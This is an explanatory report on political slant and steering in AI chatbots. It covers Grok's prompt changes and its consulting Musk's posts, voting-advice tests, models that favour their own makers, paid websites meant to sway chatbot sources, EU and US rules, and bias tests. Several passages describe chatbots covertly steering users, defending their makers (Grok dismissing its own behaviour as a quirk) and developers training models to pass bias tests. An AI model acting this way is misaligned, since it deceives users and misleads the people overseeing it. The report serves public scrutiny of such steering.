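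The episode also shows that a system prompt is an imprecise way to control a model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". An owner who wants a subtle, reliable slant would probably have to retrain the model, which takes longer but is harder for outsiders to notice.

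### Looking up the owner's opinion

That same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison, who tested it, doubted that the system prompt contained an instruction to follow Musk's views. The model may instead have learned in training that Musk owns xAI, and based its answers on his opinions without anyone instructing it to.

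xAI responded with another instruction. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a line added on 12 July, which says that Grok's answers must not stem from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

### Testing the old prompts

Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, the New York Times could test the effect of each one. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from the University of Chicago under successive versions of the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. FlowingData (2025) adds that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

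Those counts alone are weak evidence that the prompts moved Grok's answers to the right. At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If the prompts had no effect and each of those 35 answers was equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would move right roughly one time in six. But the reporters examined thousands of answers, which should average out much of the randomness, and the rightward shifts were concentrated on government and the economy. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these prompts also gave much more neutral answers. Together, these results make it very likely that the prompts caused the shift.

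Some changes to Grok's answers closely followed Musk's complaints. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok's answer to a user named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. In June, Musk objected to an answer saying that right-wing violence in the US tends to be deadlier. With the July prompt, Grok's answer to the Times was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns deaths and the other incidents, but the choice of which to count can slant an answer.

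### Grok in 2026

Newer tests of Grok have produced conflicting results. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Grok 4.3 moved towards the views of conservative users and gave liberal users centrist answers, whereas Grok 3 had accommodated liberals too. Grok 4.3 also adjusted its answers on gun control to suit users who had never mentioned guns. Vetto, an evaluation company, ranked Grok 4.3 as the most neutral of five models, with a pass rate of 72%, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vetto used long conversations in which a simulated user put pressure on the model, and other models judged the results. Both findings may be right, because a model could resist pressure well and still treat liberals and conservatives differently.

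On 21 October 2026, just before the midterms, a research group called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each. The group told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. The counts below come from 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report that analyzed the published data.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
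| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Anyone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time and GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time. These figures exclude refusals and answers that picked other candidates. As a share of all answers, Grok picked Republicans 66% of the time and GPT picked Democrats 75% of the time.

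Convovo used the versions of the models that developers build on. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so few voters would have received these answers directly. Another company's app built on either model might still give them, unless its developer had added a safeguard.

The results don't show that either owner chose a party. Musk has supported Republican groups, but GPT's answers were more one-sided than Grok's, and a lean can come from training data or search results. Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content deals with OpenAI. A licensing deal can therefore affect a chatbot's politics even if both sides signed it only for the money. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. This suggests that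 search mattered, but adding the list may also have affected the results. Convovo also found about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of words) in every request to Grok that it could neither read nor remove. They may just be instructions for using search.

### What chatbots say about their makers

Every AI company has a motive to make its chatbot defend the company. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether chatbots favour their makers, using 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. The researchers asked 21 models made by those companies to discuss each story, using 25 question templates, and scored how favourable the answers were. The key measure was whether models treated their own maker more favourably than other companies, compared with how other models treated the same stories. This accounts for some models being milder about every company and some scandals being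 worse than others.

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such tendency. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means always favourable to the maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. In one example, Grok 4.3 read about Grok consulting Musk's posts, called the behaviour "a transient reasoning quirk" and advised the user to change nothing. A user who read only that answer could not tell whether Grok would have treated OpenAI as leniently.

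Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether the companies had intended this. The pattern also varies with the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to judge a social media post about whether language models would lead by 2035 to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post was tagged with Anthropic's name. GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower probability when the tag was Google.

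### Websites written for chatbots

People who don't control a chatbot can still try to influence what it finds. The clearest evidence of a government paying for this in the US comes from a contractor for Israel. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered his firm Clock Tower X as a foreign agent in September 2025. The firm's contract included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025). Sludge (2025) reports that the contract was initially worth $6 million and ran through the public relations firm Havas.

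By July 2026 the contract had grown to $46.5 million, according to Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). That total covered work on social media, podcasts and broadcast advertising as well as chatbots. The Intercept (2026) found that some of the money had gone to a company running a mass texting campaign. Clock Tower X's websites published hundreds of articles, including one that cast doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Sludge (2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, the sites published claims that Iranians had celebrated the American and Israeli strikes. Most of the sites had only a few hundred visitors a month.

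Drop Site concluded that the effort was working. When its reporters asked Perplexity, a search chatbot, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the US, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites. But a citation doesn't show that the page changed the answer. Perplexity might have said yes anyway, since many American politicians hold that view. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times with the site in the search results and many times without it.

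Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but gave no data, and a contractor has an obvious interest in claiming success. Parscale also defended the work as fully disclosed, telling the Washington Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything" (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*). Every site does carry a notice at the bottom saying that the firm distributes the material on behalf of Israel, but someone who reads only the chatbot's answer won't see that notice unless the chatbot includes it.

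A second project backed by Israel was even more productive. The Hanover Institute, which presented itself as an American think tank, published 124 reports in nine days on subjects such as Gaza and antisemitism (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). AI wrote most of them, and Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the material, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026). Yet even official sources admit that the results have been unimpressive for the millions spent, according to a Hebrew report (וולמן, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים*, 2026). Their admission is more believable than the contractor's claim, because officials gain nothing by admitting that they wasted money. Clock Tower X's contract lists "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches as a measure of success, but no such measurement seems to be public. Israel's standing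 with Americans has kept falling, though it might have fallen further without the campaign.

American political groups are less advanced. Pat Dennis, president of the liberal group American Bridge, told NOTUS that "nobody has written that playbook yet". An August 2026 study for Democrats found that chatbots draw on party platforms and candidates' websites and often cite videos of old interviews, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. Voters may well benefit if a candidate responds by explaining a policy more clearly. They can also see that a candidate's website is partisan, which is harder to tell about a think tank they have never heard of.

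### The cases nobody has caught

Critics of AI companies argue that a few owners can quietly tilt the answers millions of people get. Finke and Casper note that a model's bias is the same in every copy, whereas human editors' biases vary. The accusation comes from both parties. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the people building AI would push their politics into every answer. In *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) replies that Musk is the one who has been caught doing this.

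Sceptics answer that steering strong enough to matter gets noticed. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and would drive users away. The May 2025 episode fits the claim that strong steering gets noticed, since Grok kept bringing up South Africa for only hours before xAI corrected the fault. Because the correction came so quickly, the episode gives little evidence about whether users would leave.

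Both sides rely on known cases, which include only the steering that somebody detected. If companies made 10 crude changes and 40 subtle ones, and outsiders caught 90% of the crude ones but only 5% of the subtle ones, the public would learn of nine crude changes and two subtle ones. Steering would look mostly clumsy and short-lived, even though four fifths of the changes were subtle and nearly all of the subtle ones would still be in place. People could also make the opposite mistake of treating a lack of known cases as a sign of hidden steering, when we would see the same lack if no company were secretly steering its chatbot.

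Changes to Grok are also unusually easy to detect, because thousands of people can compare its public replies and xAI publishes its prompts. A similar change to a chatbot that answers only in private could last much longer. So the fact that Musk is the owner who got caught is weak evidence that other owners behave better. Likewise, Israel's contracts are public because American law requires people who work for foreign governments to register. A company promoting its own interests has no such duty, and a government that runs its websites from abroad may never appear in the filings.

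Statistical tests can detect some steering that users miss. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried to detect ideological steering from the outside, using Grok 4's real system prompt as the neutral baseline. But this kind of comparison can only detect changes from the baseline, so it would miss a slant that a company had introduced before launch, because the slanted version would be the baseline.

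## Laws and company rules against slant and manipulation

No law in the European Union or the United States plainly forbids a company from giving its chatbot a hidden political slant. The EU bans manipulation only when it is likely to cause significant harm, and the American neutrality rules cover only AI that the federal government buys. China's rules are much stricter, but they exist to enforce the government's line. AI companies have made their own promises and test their models for slant, though they choose the tests themselves. There is very little public evidence that any of these measures has changed chatbots' answers about politics.

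| Measure | What it reaches | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Any part of a chatbot, if significant harm is likely | National regulators and the EU's AI Office | In force since February 2025 |
| EU duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI | What users know about the speaker | The same | In force since August 2026 |
| EU rules for very large search engines | ChatGPT's search, and perhaps its other answers | European Commission | Duties start in January 2027 |
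| US federal purchasing rules | Models sold to government agencies | The agency that buys | In force, with different terms at different agencies |
| Companies' prompts, tests and policies | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Mostly voluntary |

### The EU's ban, applied to a real experiment

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans manipulation that meets four conditions. The AI system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must cause people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And this must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever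 is higher.

Suppose a company with 10 million European users copied the hidden instruction about universal basic income that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks. The chatbot's remarks wouldn't be subliminal, because users could read them, but they would probably be manipulative, since the chatbot would be instructed to argue against each person's view without arousing suspicion. In the study, a second model checked whether each remark seemed forced. If one in the last paragraph of an answer did, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. A regulator could reasonably call that deceptive, even if every argument the chatbot made was true.

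The second condition is harder to meet because the aim must be to impair people's ability to decide, and someone who reads two sentences about the cost of a basic income can still look up the other side. However, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the instruction had little effect, because the aim is enough.

The experiment provides almost no evidence that a regulator could use on the third condition. The hidden remarks changed the share of people who would vote for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. Among 10 million users, 1 point would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close referendum, but nobody could identify those people or be sure that the remarks had swayed anyone.

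The case would probably fail on the harm condition. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests "in particular". That wording allows for other kinds of harm, so a lawyer could argue that a distorted referendum harms the public. But supporters and opponents of a basic income would disagree about whether the outcome was harmful.

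The ban probably wouldn't apply. It would be even less likely to apply to the study's open conversation, where the chatbot argued in plain view, even though that conversation was far more persuasive. The law is aimed at underhand methods, and newspapers and campaigners are free to change people's minds too. The ban would much more clearly cover a chatbot that secretly talked people out of their savings.

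Legislators could lower the harm threshold so that the ban covered hidden political steering. Regulators would then have to decide which political arguments are harmful, and a government that dislikes a chatbot's answers could abuse that power. Banning the concealment would be safer because nobody would have to judge the politics. For example, the law could require companies to disclose any instruction to favour one side of a political question.

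### Disclosure and the code of practice

The Act's existing disclosure duty is much narrower. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. This bars a chatbot from posing as a human campaign volunteer. It does nothing about slant, because users of a slanted ChatGPT already know it is AI, and in experiments a label that only said "AI" didn't make messages less persuasive.

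The Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with them. The code lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that a developer must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes the risk as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Long conversations in which people can't detect the influence are a particular concern.

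That description fits hidden political steering much better than Article 5 does, and it doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules.

The code treats manipulation mainly as a capability a model might have, which the developer assesses and reports to the AI Office. The public sees a summary at most. This focus on capability is a weakness because a company could honestly report that its model isn't dangerously persuasive and then write a system prompt that makes the model favour one candidate.

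### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may reach further. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the law's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide yearly turnover.

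The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI to assess the risks its service poses to elections, public debate and media pluralism, reduce those risks, and submit to independent audits, but it doesn't ban slant. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements it shows. These rules cover retrieval and advertising, two of the easiest ways for outsiders to influence a chatbot.

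It is less clear whether these rules cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching, which is how most people use it. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the search and chat functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission rejects that reading, OpenAI might not have to assess slant that comes from post-training when ChatGPT answers without searching.

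The duties begin in January 2027, so none of this has been tried yet. They apply only to ChatGPT. Grok, Claude and DeepSeek would need their own designations, and a chatbot with a few million European users could be badly slanted without reaching the threshold.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

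The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also lets a company meet the transparency part of this principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so that part works more like a disclosure rule than a neutrality rule. For example, xAI's instruction to Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased was public. A vendor could argue that a similar public instruction was readily accessible, but an agency could reply that the model still has to be neutral.

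Supporters' best argument is that developers' bias is real and that a buyer may refuse a biased product. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders because, according to the order, its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Several studies have also found that chatbots lean left. The order leaves the private market alone, stating that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work. That restraint may be partly practical. American courts broadly protect publishers' and platforms' choices about content, so a law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would probably face a constitutional challenge.

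### From principle to contract

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry out the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires every vendor to supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, an agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. The last item could reveal whether a Chinese developer had adjusted a model for Beijing, but it would also cover changes made to comply with EU law. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

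Agencies have written this into their contracts in quite different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains one of the stricter clauses. It requires that, by default, the AI "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias, repeat the test every year and fix problems at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions or end the contract.

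Read literally, that clause conflicts with the department's accuracy requirement, and it doesn't specify which takes priority. For example, most academic economists reject the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. A model that reports this disfavours a viewpoint, but it would mislead the user if it treated both sides as equally well supported.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, changed its wording twice. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply and named DEI as a forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" neutrality. It also listed places where a slant might enter, including training data,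 fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts. As written, the June draft covered more points of control than any other measure here, but a contractor that only resells another company's model cannot inspect most of them.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft of the GSA's AI clause, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The version that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October is much weaker. It calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually and drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any change that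 materially increases bias. If the government ends a contract over a violation, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the model is capped at 25% of the order's value.

A day later, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template language to adapt to each contract, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company selling the same model to two departments could therefore have to guarantee neutrality to one and make reasonable efforts toward it for the other.

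### Who decides what is neutral

Critics fear that the government will define neutrality to suit itself. In comments on the March draft, four civil liberties and democracy groups objected that it didn't explain what terms such as "objectivity" would mean in practice (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026). They also argued that ideological neutrality can't be technically defined or measured, and that a rule contradicts itself if it demands neutrality while naming one disfavoured viewpoint.

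The third objection was sound, and officials seem to have accepted it, since the budget office's guidance and GSA's later texts leave out the reference to DEI. The second objection goes too far, because researchers do measure slant in several ways, such as asking people of both parties to rate answers or comparing a model's replies to opposite requests. But these methods give conflicting results. Different tests have ranked Grok among the most left-leaning, the most conservative and the most neutral models. Whoever picks the test can therefore strongly influence which models pass.

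GSA's power to run its own tests is the most worrying part of the clause. Pullin and colleagues explain that under the June draft, the government didn't have to reveal its questions or methods unless it used the results to act against a contractor. A company that doesn't know how its model will be tested might make it agree with the administration to be safe. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought that the final clause left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, but called it a better balance than the drafts.

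The federal government has already used its purchasing power against an AI company. Earlier in 2026, Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute over its possible use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and nearly a dozen quickly did. The dispute wasn't about slant, but it shows that an administration can quickly punish an AI company without proving that its model is biased.

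The little evidence there is doesn't suggest that the order has made chatbots more neutral. Eleven months after Trump signed it, the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind several chatbots (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments. Google's gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, and even Grok's cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The test came before GSA's clause took effect, and it didn't cover the versions that agencies use. A company can comply by giving its government customers a different system prompt, without changing the public's chatbot.

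### State laws

American states have mostly legislated against other dangers. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. The law protects people from this deception, but judging by Chen and colleagues' experiment, it probably doesn't make them harder to persuade.

Since January 2026 Texas has banned building or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. The ban doesn't cover political persuasion. A newer California law requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, which it defines by deaths and property damage on a huge scale. A chatbot that quietly favoured one candidate for governor would break none of these laws as long as it didn't claim to be human.

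### Promises, prompts and election policies

Companies control everything the laws struggle to regulate, so their own rules matter more than voluntary rules usually do. OpenAI, for example, has pledged not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages. The pledge has some legal force because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims about a product. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle sue a company that broke such a promise, but someone would first have to discover the breach.

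Published system prompts make that easier, as the New York Times' test of Grok's instructions showed. In late 2025, xAI and Anthropic were publishing theirs, but their main American competitors weren't. The system prompt is also only one way to control a chatbot, and outsiders can't confirm that the published text is all the model receives.

Companies' election policies cover both what customers may do with a model and what the chatbot itself will tell voters. OpenAI forbids using its models for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in 2025 and now allows ordinary political content but forbids deception and the targeting of voters. A company may apply its policy on what chatbots tell voters in its own app but not in the version it sells to developers, as Convovo's test of voting advice showed.

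### How an even-handedness test works

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for political slant, and American agencies may now ask vendors for results of this kind. The commonest design uses pairs of opposite requests. A tester asks for an essay in favour of voter ID laws and, in a separate conversation, for an essay against them. Another language model reads both answers and judges whether they are equally thorough, willing and free of disclaimers. The score is

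even-handedness = pairs judged even-handed ÷ all pairs

Here is an invented test with four pairs.

| Pair of requests | First answer | Second answer | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For and against higher taxes | Full essay | Full essay | Even-handed |
| For and against voter ID laws | Full essay | Essay with a disclaimer in every paragraph | Not even-handed |
| For and against abortion limits | Refusal | Refusal | Even-handed |
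| Vaccines are safe, vaccines cause autism | Confident essay | Equally confident essay | Even-handed |

The model scores 75%. The test detects the disclaimers, which a person who saw only one of the essays might miss. But a model can also score well by refusing everyone, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. Treating a falsehood as respectfully as a fact also raises the score, and detecting that would require a test of accuracy.

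Anthropic first published its even-handedness test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and above GPT-5 (89%). The test is more believable because Anthropic published results that put two competitors ahead of its own model. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, did not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error for that result in the pages it checked.

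Those details matter. If the newer test had the same layout as the first, each topic had nine pairs. A model that was slanted in every pair on one topic and even-handed on the other 149 would score

1,341 ÷ 1,350 ≈ 99.3%

so a company could tilt all its answers about a single law and still report 99%.

The site also ran its own small test of two Claude models, using 36 pairs and a judge from outside Anthropic. The models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model that failed 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36 pairs (0.92^36).

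Paired requests also miss some of the most likely kinds of slant. Most people ask whether a policy is a good idea rather than requesting an essay on one side, and that question has no opposite to compare it with. The requests also come from anonymous strangers, but Timoneda found that models answer differently once users have revealed their politics. And the tests measure whether answers lean left or right, while Velez and colleagues point out that an AI company is more likely to push policies in which it has a stake. Their example is basic income, which a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied. Promoting it might not register as partisan, because politicians from Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas.

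OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, avoids some of these problems. It has about 500 questions, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged, and scores each answer for five faults, such as giving a personal political opinion, covering only one side, or inflaming the user's own view. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That sounds negligible, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of them did, about the share of Claude's US conversations that concerned elections in September 2026, then biased answers could make up as much as

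0.01% ÷ 0.5% = 2%

of the political ones. Even 2% is hard to square with the Post's finding that OpenAI's model argued almost entirely from the left. The two tests used different models, and they probably also disagree about what bias is. An answer can be polite, impersonal and accurate, and still leave out every argument that a conservative would make.

### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

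The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and the company rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

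Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

OpenAI's decision is defensible. A framework built around catastrophes suits bioweapons better than influence on opinions, and a model can be persuasive without crossing a dramatic threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that small models can also be trained to persuade, so monitoring only the most powerful ones would miss part of the problem. But removing the persuasion category ended a commitment to measure persuasion before each release and act on the result. The EU's code, which OpenAI signed, partly restores that commitment by requiring the company to assess manipulation.

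Both frameworks are designed mainly for dangerous abilities and people who misuse them. Neither does much about the case that worries critics most, in which a company steers its own chatbot. The company that would have to report the problem would then be the one causing it.

### Audits from outside

Independent audits don't depend on a company's honesty in the same way. Auditors who keep asking a chatbot the same questions could notice when its answers become more political. Velez and colleagues point out that steering users towards one party would be easier to catch than steering them on one issue, because it would change answers on many topics.

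Detecting a small change in a chatbot's slant looks practical. If half of its answers to a set of questions favour one side and a new instruction raises the share to 55%, an auditor needs about 1,560 answers from before the change and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting it. Software could collect those quickly. Greene and Shapiro gathered nearly 90,000 for their study of Kremlin propaganda, and with the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab they are now measuring how often models repeat narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's elections. They want businesses and other organisations to pay for more tools like theirs, at what they call a tiny fraction of the money going into AI. They would benefit from that funding, but their cost estimate is plausible.

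The usual objection is that companies can train for any test auditors publish. A developer could teach its model to give balanced answers to the 1,350 published pairs without changing how it answers other political questions. This could also happen by accident if the published questions ended up in the model's training data.

Keeping a test's questions secret stops developers from training for them, but then outsiders can't check the test for bias. NewsGuard has faced that criticism, and it is more serious when the tester is a government that can cancel a developer's contract. Auditors can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing their method and half of their questions, then releasing the other half once they have replaced it. If a model scores 99% on the public half and 85% on the hidden half, its developer has probably trained for the test. Generating new questions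 from each week's news, as Greene and Shapiro's software could do, would make such training even harder. If the test is broad enough, though, training for it may make the model fairer.

Access to data is the harder problem. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI if it helps them study risks to society. Unvetted researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this may amount to very little, because conversations with ChatGPT are private, while a social network has millions of public posts. Vetted researchers could ask for more, such as how often ChatGPT cites particular outlets in political answers. The yearly audits required by the law are more thorough, though OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor.

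Even with better access, auditors could easily miss steering that targets particular users, such as people whose chatbot remembers that they are undecided voters in a swing state. Volunteers can lend their accounts, as 160 people did for the Princeton team, but a company could avoid detection by exempting only a few groups from the steering. A regulator could instead require companies to keep a dated copy of every system prompt, including any that only some users receive, and could compare the prompts with the chatbot's answers when somebody complains. This would cost very little, but it wouldn't expose a slant that came from training, which leaves no instruction to read.
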